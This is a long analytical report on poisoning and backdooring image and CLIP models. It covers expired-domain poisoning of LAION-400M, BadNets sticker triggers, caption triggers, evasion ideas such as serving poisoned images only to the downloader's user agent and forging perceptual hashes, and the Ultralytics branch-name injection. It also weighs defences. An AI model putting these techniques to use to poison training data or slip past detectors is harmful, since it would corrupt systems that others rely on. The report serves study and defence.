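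Expired domains accounted for 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 2.9 million. By buying some of these domains, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.05 per cent of the dataset, about 204,000 images. Control of 0.01 per cent, or roughly 40,800 images, would have cost $60 a year. The price was low because some expired domains hosted a great many images.

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains. But Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy expired domains hosting 0.1 per cent of the images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, so some of the earliest had stopped working before the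 release.

### Counting downloads

An attacker who buys an expired domain can only replace images for people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded who requested the images. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders were no worse off than if the domain had stayed expired. A notice on each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

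The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other automated visitors. The team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's pictures on the team's domains, including some on each of the six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images released in 2018, these rules cut the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. Many visitors also requested the pictures in the order of the dataset's list. That order is random, so visitors who followed it were very probably downloading the dataset.

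Over six months the team counted more than 800 downloads across all the datasets that they could have poisoned. LAION-400M accounted for at least ten a month, or about 60 in total. The method misses people who spread a download over several internet addresses or wanted only part of a dataset, so the true number is probably higher. Nobody knows how many of the 800 downloads led to a trained model.

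### One picture under a thousand captions

An attacker who buys domains can change pictures but not captions, and controls only a tiny part of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that is enough to manipulate a CLIP model, which learns from captions instead of a fixed set of classes.

CLIP turns every picture and caption into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as its caption's list, and away from those of other captions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with the name of each class, such as "apple", and chooses the name with the highest cosine.

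The team picked ten class names. For each, they found 1,000 images that were hosted on cheap expired domains and had captions mentioning the name. Buying the domains for all ten would have cost no more than $1,000. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they then replaced each group of 1,000 images with copies of a single unrelated image and trained a model on the whole dataset.

Each group made up only 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. That can be enough because the model only has to learn to associate one particular picture with apples, so the attacker's copies do not have to outnumber the genuine pictures of apples. The model was trained on that picture 1,000 times in each of 32 passes through the data, always with a caption that mentioned apples. Few if any other captions would have taught it a different association.

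The finished model gave the attacker's label to 60 per cent of the chosen pictures, which is six out of ten. In a second test within the same training run, the team put ten harmless pictures under captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then classed about nine of them as unsafe. (The paper gives this result as "above 90%" in one place and 90 per cent in another.)

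These percentages are rough because they come from ten pictures each and one training run, and a 95 per cent interval for the first result runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. Even 31 per cent would be worrying, because $60 could buy 40 times as many images as each attack used, although an attacker who needs particular captions has to pay more per image. The damage is narrow, however, because each attack changed how the model treated one picture chosen in advance, and the safety filter blocked harmless pictures but did not let unsafe ones through. An attacker who wanted to control the model's response to many different pictures would normally plant a hidden trigger.

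### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they compared images by similarity and found only one such domain among those with more than ten images. A speculator had bought it, and its server returned an advertisement in place of every image. An exact comparison of hashes turned up two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded their images.

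Researchers compared the LAION-400M data from November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

This is weak evidence that nobody had used the attack, because the team checked only about one in a thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that served at least one altered picture. The search also ended before the team published the method, so it provides no evidence about later years.

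A careful attacker could also be hard to spot. When img2dataset requested a picture, it identified itself as an old version of Firefox, and requests with exactly that description made up 77 per cent of the traffic to the team's domains. A malicious server could send the poisoned picture only to visitors with that description and the original to everyone else, so anyone who checked the link in an ordinary browser would see nothing wrong.

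Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures only in their own copy of the dataset, but later accounts sometimes describe the experiment as an attack. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists it among prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning.

### What a strict check would discard

The team proposed a simple defence, in which the dataset's makers compute a cryptographic hash of each image when they collect it and add the hash to the list. The download program then hashes each file it receives and discards the file if the hashes differ. This stops the attack completely, provided that the makers computed the hash before the attacker replaced the image.

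It also discards every image that a website has resized, cropped, re-encoded or replaced with a sharper copy. The team measured these changes in two ways.

| | CC3M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Images on the list | 3.3 million | 408 million |
| Period | 2018 to 2023 | November 2021 to April 2022 |
| Test for a change | Different cryptographic hash | CLIP cosine below 0.99 |
| Changed | 1.8 million | 175 million |
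| No longer online | 0.4 million | Not reported |
| Left after discarding these | 1.1 million (33%) | At most 233 million (57%) |

The CC3M column shows that a strict check would remove two-thirds of the dataset, mostly because of changes unrelated to an attack.

The LAION-400M column is only a rough guide. Nobody had saved the original files, so the team could not compare hashes and instead compared the lists of numbers that CLIP computes from the pictures. This test can miss changes that a hash would catch, such as re-encoding. It may also overcount changes. The count of changed pictures was 175 million in April 2022 and only 183 million in August. If websites had really altered 175 million pictures in the first five months, one would expect well over 100 million more in the next four. Some of the apparent changes may have come from differences in how LAION and the team prepared the pictures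 before running CLIP, in which case the files might still match.

The number of pictures lost to a strict hash check also depends on when someone downloads the dataset. The check should reject few pictures a week after release but may reject most of them five years later. LAION made its hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Carlini and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy a model would lose if developers trained it only on pictures that match their hashes.

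The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. They compared the problem to well-known flaws in web databases, which still cause harm because people do not always apply the known fix. The reply is a good one, but their own figures suggest that the fix here, unlike protecting a database from malicious commands, would mean discarding two-thirds of the data.

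### Why a tolerant check is weaker

Checking downloaded images against perceptual hashes would keep most of the harmlessly altered pictures. COYO-700M includes such hashes. The check would also catch a careless attacker who put the same photograph of a dog at 1,000 addresses, since the photograph would not resemble the pictures it replaced.

But the list is public, so the attacker can read the hash that each replacement must match. If the check uses the 64-bit hash described earlier, the attacker can lighten or darken parts of the dog photograph until its grid of grey cells gives the same 64 bits as the missing picture, then repeat this for the other 999. Each version must stay similar enough to the dog for the model to learn the same thing from all of them.

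Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled perceptual hashes, and conclude that checking images against such hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" their attack. They did not train a model on images altered to pass this check, and the alterations might reduce the attack's success rate. A check based on CLIP embeddings has the same weakness, since attackers can alter an image to match those too.

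### Which datasets and tools check hashes

Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of all ten datasets, and the makers of six added cryptographic hashes to their lists. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had none.

| Dataset | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M, CC3M, Conceptual 12M, three parts of LAION-5B | Cryptographic, added after the warning |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Cryptographic |
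| COYO-700M | Perceptual only |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic, but most download scripts ignored them |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC (2023) | None when the team last reported |

A hash protects users only if the download program compares it with the downloaded image. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub. Only one script for each dataset could check hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

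The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, but *img2dataset* listed it as off by default in June 2024. Even with the option off, the program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of each picture, which a hurried user could mistake for a check. The documentation recommends the option to users who want to be "extra safe", but warns that some of the pictures it rejects are still good. The program was still available in August 2026 from *img2dataset*, its page on the Python Package Index.

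LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the much larger successor to LAION-400M, in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected images of child abuse. LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the dataset and released it again as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. LAION had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. It compared these with hashes supplied by child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

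According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry in the new list contains an image's hash and address. LAION writes that the hashes "ensure that no previously unknown image samples can enter" a training set, but this is true only if developers turn on the hash comparison. Interest in the list is still high. As of June 2026, its main English part had 4,269 downloads in a month, though these were of the list, not the pictures. Users have to log in and share their contact details, but an attacker can do that too, or use an older copy.

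LAION calls its image hashes MD5, while Carlini and colleagues say that LAION released SHA-256 hashes. Attackers can create two files with the same MD5 hash, but they have no practical way to match the hash of somebody else's picture. Checking MD5 hashes would therefore stop an attacker who buys a domain after LAION has computed them. It might not stop someone who already had a picture on the list at that time and had prepared a harmful image with the same hash.

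Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so LAION presumably computed the hashes from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before then, the replacement would pass the hash check. Downloaders should also reject any image that has no recorded hash, because a domain that was dead when LAION computed the hashes could come back under a new owner.

Even researchers who study poisoning have had to trust their data. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper about a defence against poisoning, acknowledges that poisoning CC3M is practical but assumes that its own copy, from January 2022, is clean.

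### The 2025 government guidance

In May 2025 the NSA and its partners recommended the hash check in non-binding guidance that also advises encrypting and signing AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addressed the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

The NSA asks dataset makers to attach a cryptographic hash to every item, and developers to discard any item that does not match its hash. It does not mention how much data this removes, a serious omission for anyone who wants to use an old list of image URLs. A developer who followed the advice with CC3M in 2023 would have kept a third of the dataset.

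Dataset makers should also download the images on their own lists from time to time, examine any that have changed, and remove them or flag them for review. The download is practical, since img2dataset can fetch LAION-400M in under four days, but examining the results would take people too long. At one image a second without sleep, a person would need five and a half years to look at 175 million. Software would have to do nearly all of the examining, and software that tolerates harmless changes has the same weakness as a perceptual hash.

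Pictures gathered straight from the web have no earlier version to compare against. The NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would work for famous paintings and product photographs, but most holiday photos and local news pictures appear on only one site. The NSA also advises organisations that cannot check their data to avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

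It also tells developers to sign a dataset when they receive it and to verify it before each training run. This protects the copy on their own disks, but if an image had changed on the web before the download, the developer would sign the changed image along with the rest.

### Checks that keep more of the pictures

Deleting links to expired domains would remove almost no usable images from a dataset, because those links return no pictures. In August 2022, this would have removed the 2.9 million addresses in LAION-400M that an attacker might have taken over by buying their domains. The deletion has to be repeated regularly because other domains keep expiring, and it doesn't protect people who use an old copy of the list.

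Developers could also discard altered pictures only where the domain has changed hands. Carlini and colleagues searched for this pattern to find attacks but did not test it as a filter. They found so few such domains in CC3M that the filter would keep nearly all the harmlessly altered pictures. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, and registration records are not always reliable.

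Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) presents a tool that makes a compact fingerprint of a dataset, so that people can compare two copies without exchanging the images. It uses MinHash, which in its basic version hashes every item, keeps the smallest result, and repeats this with many different hash functions. For each function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

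The fingerprint is useful for telling which dataset somebody used, but it's unlikely to reveal a small attack. If two copies of LAION-400M differ in 1,000 pictures, each value in the fingerprint has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of differing, so even fingerprints of 10,000 values would match about 95 per cent of the time. In practice, two untampered copies would differ in far more than 1,000 pictures because of dead links.

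A more promising approach is to look for pictures that are unlike the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, then compares the model's numerical representation of each picture with those of about 1,000 others chosen at random. An ordinary picture usually has fairly close neighbours in the sample. A poisoned one is close mainly to other poisoned ones, and if they make up 0.01 per cent of the data, there is a 90 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. In that case, the poisoned picture stands out because its nearest neighbours in the sample are far away.

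In a test on CC3M, the researchers paired one randomly chosen image with captions containing "banana", much as Carlini and colleagues had done with apples. The best methods' AUC (the measure used for the CT scan detectors) was 99.96 per cent with one model design and 98.5 per cent with another.

The researchers could also discard the most suspicious tenth of the dataset without noticeably harming the model, partly because websites had already replaced many pictures by accident. Some addresses now returned a notice that the image was no longer available, and the list still paired that notice with the old caption. Only 2.3 million of CC3M's 3.3 million image-caption pairs could still be downloaded.

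Discarding a tenth of LAION-400M would remove about 41 million images, far fewer than the 175 million that had apparently changed. The researchers tested their detectors only on sets of up to 12 million images, and a developer has to train a model on the poisoned data before the search can begin. For CC3M, training took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the search took another 15 minutes on four.

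## Hidden triggers planted through training images

The attack on LAION-400M changed how a model treated one picture, which the attacker had to choose in advance. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen answer for almost any picture that contains the trigger, and handles other pictures normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the classic demonstration with a traffic sign reader that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it.

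### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays another company to train a model and then tests it on private images. The company can train the model however it likes, provided the model passes the test. The researchers found that the company could plant a hidden trigger in a model that still passed by adding altered images to the training set.

The first experiment used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The model gave the answer the attacker had chosen for at least 99.9 per cent of the altered digits, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

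The researchers used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. They repeated this using a drawing of a bomb or a flower instead of the square.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
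|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably accept any of these models. But the bomb model recognised only 76.3 per cent of genuine speed limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the clean model, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

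The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This one photograph shows that the trigger can work on a real road, but not how often it would.

### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

Developers often download a model that someone else has trained and retrain part of it for their own task. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored model of American traffic signs on clean pictures of five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained the final layers from scratch.

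| Swedish model | Accuracy without sticker | Accuracy with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on the backdoored model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Built on a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The second model's score fell by about 13 points when the sticker was present. The clean model's score fell by 2.5 points, presumably because the sticker hid part of the sign, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points of the second model's drop.

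The backdoor survived because the layers the team kept contained neurons that responded only to the sticker. For the third model, the team multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before retraining. This produced the 25 per cent drop reported in the paper's abstract, but also made the model worse on ordinary signs. The team reports that loss as 3 per cent, while the paper's tables show a gap of 4.4 points from the clean model.

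The retrained model made more mistakes on images with the sticker, but the attacker no longer controlled the answer, having not chosen which Swedish class the model would predict.

### Why the model learns the trigger

Training reduces the average loss over the clean and the poisoned images together. With the loss described earlier, the quantity for N images is:

L = (1/N) × [sum over clean images of −ln p(true label) + sum over poisoned images of −ln p(attacker's label)]

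Suppose the set contains 900 ordinary stop signs and 100 with a sticker and the label "speed limit". A model that ignores the sticker cannot tell the two groups apart. The best it can do is give every stop sign a probability of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "speed limit", for an average loss of:

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

A model that detects the sticker can assign a probability of 0.99 to the listed label in both groups, which lowers the average loss to 0.01. Training therefore produces a sticker detector without anyone changing the training code. The sticker is easy to learn because it appears in all 100 poisoned images and none of the others, so every poisoned image pushes the weights in much the same direction. The 900 ordinary signs keep the model predicting "stop" when there is no sticker, so a test on ordinary signs finds little wrong.

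### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers report clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger that it assigns to the attacker's class.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 signs in a test set, so its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. The tester then adds the sticker to the 700 signs that are not speed limit signs. The model classifies 630 of them as speed limit signs, so the attack success rate is also 90 per cent.

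The tester leaves out the 300 genuine speed limit signs because they would count as successes even without a backdoor. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), includes every test image. If the model read all 300 signs as speed limits, that formula would give the same model a success rate of 93 per cent.

### Poisoned images with the right label

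The BadNets training set contained stop signs labelled as speed limits, which anyone who looked through it could notice. Abbasi and colleagues call such poisons "dirty-label" and contrast them with "clean-label" poisons, whose labels are plausible.

An attacker might make a clean-label poison by adding the trigger to a genuine image of a speed limit sign and keeping the correct label. This has little effect by itself, because the model can already recognise the sign without the trigger. The attacker therefore also makes the sign harder to recognise, either with small pixel changes calculated to confuse the model or by generating a blurred mixture of two classes. The model can then reduce its loss more easily by relying on the trigger. A person checking the training set sees a slightly odd picture of a speed limit sign with the correct label.

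### Poisoning CLIP

CLIP has no fixed labels, so the attacker uses captions. Suppose a few hundred unrelated pictures carry the same small patch, and each has a caption about bananas. The patch is the only thing these pictures share, so the model learns to associate it with bananas and will later classify a picture of a dog with the patch added as a banana.

The attack need not make the model noticeably worse. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that poisoning datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images did not significantly lower any model's accuracy on clean pictures.

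Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, cite earlier findings that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning as little as 0.01 per cent of the training pairs, and can attack a single chosen picture by poisoning only 0.0001 per cent. In a set of 3 million pairs, that would be 300 for the backdoor and three for the single picture.

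In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) focused on writing better poisoned captions, using a dataset of a million image-caption pairs. They selected captions whose background details suited the attacker's class, then used a language model to write more like them. When the attack targeted single pictures, the success rate levelled off at about 35 poisoned captions per picture, and the poisoned model gave the attacker's label to 23 of the 24 target pictures.

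Researchers have also put triggers in captions instead of pictures. They paired each of 20 boat pictures with five captions containing the made-up word "zx", poisoning 100 pairs in a million. When they later added "zx" to an unrelated search, the model ranked a boat picture first about 93 per cent of the time. An attacker can write the captions by publishing new web pages before the dataset's makers collect their links, but not by buying an expired domain. Text triggers also survive the resizing and compression that can spoil a pattern of pixels.

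### Does the count or the fraction matter?

Larger training sets make an attack harder if it needs a fixed fraction of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of samples. The best evidence comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoor's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data, both in the main training and in later fine-tuning. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

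The evidence for images is weaker. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers worked poorly on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, when they were in 1 per cent of the training samples, but worked consistently at about 5 per cent. Raising the percentage also raised the number of poisoned samples, so this test cannot show which increase made the triggers more reliable.

Yao and colleagues used 35 captions for each picture, or 0.0035 per cent of their data, and their attack worked on 96 per cent of the pictures. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each picture in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent, and their attack worked on 60 per cent. The second fraction was 14 times smaller, but the attack still worked on most pictures, which suggests that the fraction alone does not decide the outcome. The captions and the length of training also differed, so this rough comparison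 does not show that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest way to stop a backdoor is to filter out poisoned images before training. Abbasi and colleagues judge that filters work against many poisons with wrong labels and visible patches. Filters work less well against triggers that vary between images, and are useless if someone has edited the model's weights directly.

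Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, detect triggers by comparing the outputs of two models. They added 1,500 poisoned pairs to a set of 3 million, so that a coloured patch made CLIP label a picture as an umbrella. They then used a second model, which outlines the objects in a picture. If CLIP's label was "umbrella" and the second model could not find one, the picture probably contained a trigger. The method detected between 87 and 90 per cent of the triggers.

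That may not be enough, because a filter with a 90 per cent detection rate would leave 150 of those 1,500 pairs, and Yao and colleagues needed only 100 for their "zx" trigger. The two attacks are different, but when so few samples can plant a backdoor, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Hossain and colleagues instead use their detector to work out which classes the attack has affected and to choose a small set of clean pictures for retraining the model.

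### Breaking the link during training

RoCLIP, a method from 2023, leaves the poisoned pictures in the training set but changes which captions they are trained with. At intervals during training, it matches each picture with the most similar caption in a large random pool and uses that caption instead of the original. If an attacker has captioned a picture of a dog with a patch as bananas, the picture will probably get a caption about a dog, so the model doesn't learn to connect the patch with bananas.

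RoCLIP compares one list of numbers for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, which can miss details. Zhang and colleagues instead compare parts of the picture with individual words, using a technique called optimal transport. The program measures how different each part is from each word, then matches all the parts to all the words so that the total difference is as small as possible.

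Suppose a picture consists of a dog and some grass, each with a weight of one half, and its caption is "dog, lawn". Matching the dog to "dog" costs 0.1, matching the grass to "lawn" costs 0.2, and the other two pairings cost 0.8 or more. The cheapest total is:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15

If the caption were "ripe banana" and every pairing had a penalty of at least 0.7, the total would also be at least 0.7, so the program would choose a caption with a lower total from its pool of 10,000.

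The table shows the results for a million captioned images. SafeCLIP, another earlier method, sorts the image-caption pairs into safe and risky ones, then trains the model to match images with captions only on the safe pairs.

| Training method | Success with a patch | Success with a right-looking caption | Success against one chosen picture | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.3% | 71.0% | 93.8% | 10.4% |
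| RoCLIP | 11.7% | 5.3% | 56.3% | 9.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Optimal transport | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.1% |

The accuracy figures are averages over ten test collections. They are very low because a million pairs is a tiny training set for CLIP, so it is hard to say how much accuracy a full-sized model would lose with these methods. Zhang and colleagues write that their method cut the success rate to zero on every dataset, but their results include 6.25 per cent on one, apparently one picture in 16. They also concede that the matching takes extra computing time, which could limit its use on very large sets.

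Yao and colleagues show that how well a defence works depends heavily on the attack. Their attack, which used improved captions, still succeeded against 17 of 24 pictures when the model was trained with RoCLIP, and against about 64 per cent with SafeCLIP. Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, but none used captions like these.

After the main training, CleanCLIP fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean picture-text pairs and also trains the picture and text halves separately, so that the model relies less on the false connection between them. Yao and colleagues' attack still succeeded against 18 of 24 pictures after this fine-tuning.

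### Inspecting a finished model

A customer who receives only the finished model cannot filter its training data. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trigger in the model itself. It is designed to catch a dishonest contractor who adapts CLIP to a customer's classes by training a small additional network and leaving CLIP unchanged, so most of its results concern that kind of attacker rather than someone who poisons pictures on the web.

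For each class, their program starts with random noise and adjusts it until adding the noise to unrelated pictures makes the model choose that class. The noise can change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. Noise this faint seldom works unless the class has a backdoor, in which case the search tends to find a pattern similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor. The program scores each class by how often the noise works and how easily the search found it, and reports a backdoor if any score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

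In a test on 50 models, 40 of them with a backdoor, the program classified 47 correctly, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. All three errors involved classes that the model had trouble telling apart anyway. The program's AUC was 0.973, while two older methods scored 0.687 and 0.495, the latter no better than guessing.

Searching 50 classes takes less than an hour on a high-end graphics processor, but in these tests the list of classes always included the attacker's. A customer who had 1,000 classes and didn't know which one the attacker chose would need closer to 20 hours.

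Jindal and colleagues also tried to defeat their own program by training a backdoored model to ignore patterns that were similar but not identical to the trigger, so that an approximate search would fail. The program still detected the backdoors reliably, and the disguise reduced the real trigger's success rate from 98 to 64 per cent. This is better evidence than most defences have, though another attacker might find a better disguise. The team has not tested triggers that are ordinary objects, such as a pair of glasses.

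### Removing the backdoor

The noise that CLIP-Inspector finds can also help repair a backdoored model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labelled pictures and briefly retrained the model on them. The average attack success rate fell from 84.4 to 6.1 per cent, and accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent. An attacker who could submit many pictures would still succeed about once in 16 attempts.

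Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove a backdoor by subtraction. They first make it stronger, by training the poisoned model a little more on pictures with the trigger and the attacker's captions. The resulting change in the weights shows which direction strengthens the backdoor, and they move the original weights the opposite way:

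cleaned weights = poisoned weights − α × (weights after extra training − poisoned weights)

If the extra training raises one of the poisoned model's weights from 0.50 to 0.53, and α is 4, the cleaned weight is 0.50 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.38. The team chooses α by testing values on a separate set of pictures. The method works only if the changes that strengthen the backdoor have little effect on ordinary pictures, which seems to be true of CLIP.

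The table compares this method with the alternatives on the larger of two CLIP models. BadCLIP is an attack that optimises its patch specifically for CLIP. (Jindal and colleagues tested a different attack with the same name.)

| Defence | Plain patch: attack success | Plain patch: clean accuracy | BadCLIP: attack success | BadCLIP: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 74.9% | 100.0% | 74.8% |
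| RoCLIP, used for fine-tuning | 97.6% | 72.1% | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 1.4% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Subtraction, trigger known | 0.1% | 74.2% | 0.1% | 72.7% |
| Subtraction, trigger reconstructed | 15.3% | 74.3% | Not possible | Not possible |

The RoCLIP row is a little unfair because RoCLIP was designed for pre-training, not for repairing a trained model. CleanCLIP removes the plain patch trigger but lowers accuracy by about six points, and by about ten on the smaller model. It fails against BadCLIP nearly three-quarters of the time.

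Subtraction does far better and needs only 1,500 pictures with the trigger, whereas CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs. But the defender has to have the trigger. For cases where the defender doesn't, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed it with DECREE, a program that searches a model for suspicious patterns. DECREE cannot detect BadCLIP, so they had nothing to subtract. An attacker who can hide the trigger from the search can therefore keep the backdoor, however good the removal method is.

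### Screening pictures as they arrive

An organisation that uses someone else's model over the internet cannot inspect or change the model's weights, but it can still check each picture before sending it. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, a program that divides a picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how much the list of numbers returned by the model changes. Covering a bit of sky usually changes little, but covering a trigger can change the result completely. The program then outlines the objects in the sensitive cells, paints over suspicious ones with plausible background, and sends the repaired picture to the model.

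On one collection of small photographs, this defence cut the average success rate of four older attacks from 98.4 to 3.2 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0 to 84.0 per cent. On ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the success rate fell from 98.1 to 4.2 per cent and accuracy from 58.3 to 54.7 per cent. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet is uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures, 52.4 and 58.4 per cent, for what appears to be the same test with a physical trigger. Accuracy without the defence is also surprisingly low for ten classes that are supposed to be easy.

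Screening each ImageNet picture took about 0.95 seconds with an 8 by 8 grid. The stolen Flock camera generated about 76,000 images on an average day, so screening all of them would take one similar graphics processor 20 hours. Checking one image per vehicle would take less than an hour.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test an attacker who knew how CLIPGuard works. Such an attacker could spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture, so that covering any one cell of the grid made little difference. One of the attacks they tested blends its trigger into the picture. It was the most successful of the four older attacks against CLIPGuard on both collections, but it worked only about 6 per cent of the time. A trigger designed specifically to avoid the grid might work more often.

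### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some image owners use poisoning to protect their work. Nightshade, a free program that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024, alters artworks so that they damage image generators trained on them without permission. It tries to corrupt what the generator learns about an ordinary word such as "dog" rather than planting a hidden trigger.

The program makes small changes to a picture of a dog until a generator's software represents it with nearly the same numbers as a picture of a cat. People still see a dog, and the caption still says "dog", so the picture is a clean-label poison. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when someone asks for dogs. The Chicago team reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for one such word in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator.

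In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which removes the alterations Nightshade makes to pictures. They ran Nightshade on their own pictures to get as many examples as they wanted, with and without the changes. They then trained a neural network on these examples to work out what Nightshade had added to a picture, so that they could subtract it. LightShed recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy.

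Defenders against BadCLIP had no examples of its trigger to learn from, but anyone can download Nightshade and make altered images to learn from. Artists who use Nightshade are also at a disadvantage because they have to publish first. A company that copied their pictures in 2024 can clean them with a tool from 2025, but the artists cannot strengthen the alteration in copies they no longer control.

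## Malware in the Ultralytics vision library

Malicious code in the software that trains or runs a model takes effect as soon as a developer starts the program, whereas poisoned pictures have no effect until someone trains a model on them. The American company Ultralytics publishes a Python package that trains and runs YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of models that find objects in pictures. The package had 61 million downloads by December 2024, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). That month, an attacker published four versions of the package containing malware.

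The attacker who put malware in the Ultralytics library mainly wanted computing time, but malicious code inside the library can also read a pipeline's images. The pipeline has to decrypt them before YOLO can process them, so encrypting the archive does not prevent this, however strong the encryption.

### From a branch name to a published package

Ultralytics kept its source code on GitHub and used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically when something happens, such as a stranger proposing a change. One script fixed the formatting of proposed changes. It had access to the project's tokens, which are passwords that programs use to log in, and it pasted the name of the proposer's branch, or working copy of the code, into a system command. The attacker chose a branch name that was itself a command, and the build machine ran it.

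Ultralytics had already fixed this flaw on 14 August, the day the researcher Adnan Khan reported it, but reintroduced it ten days later, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

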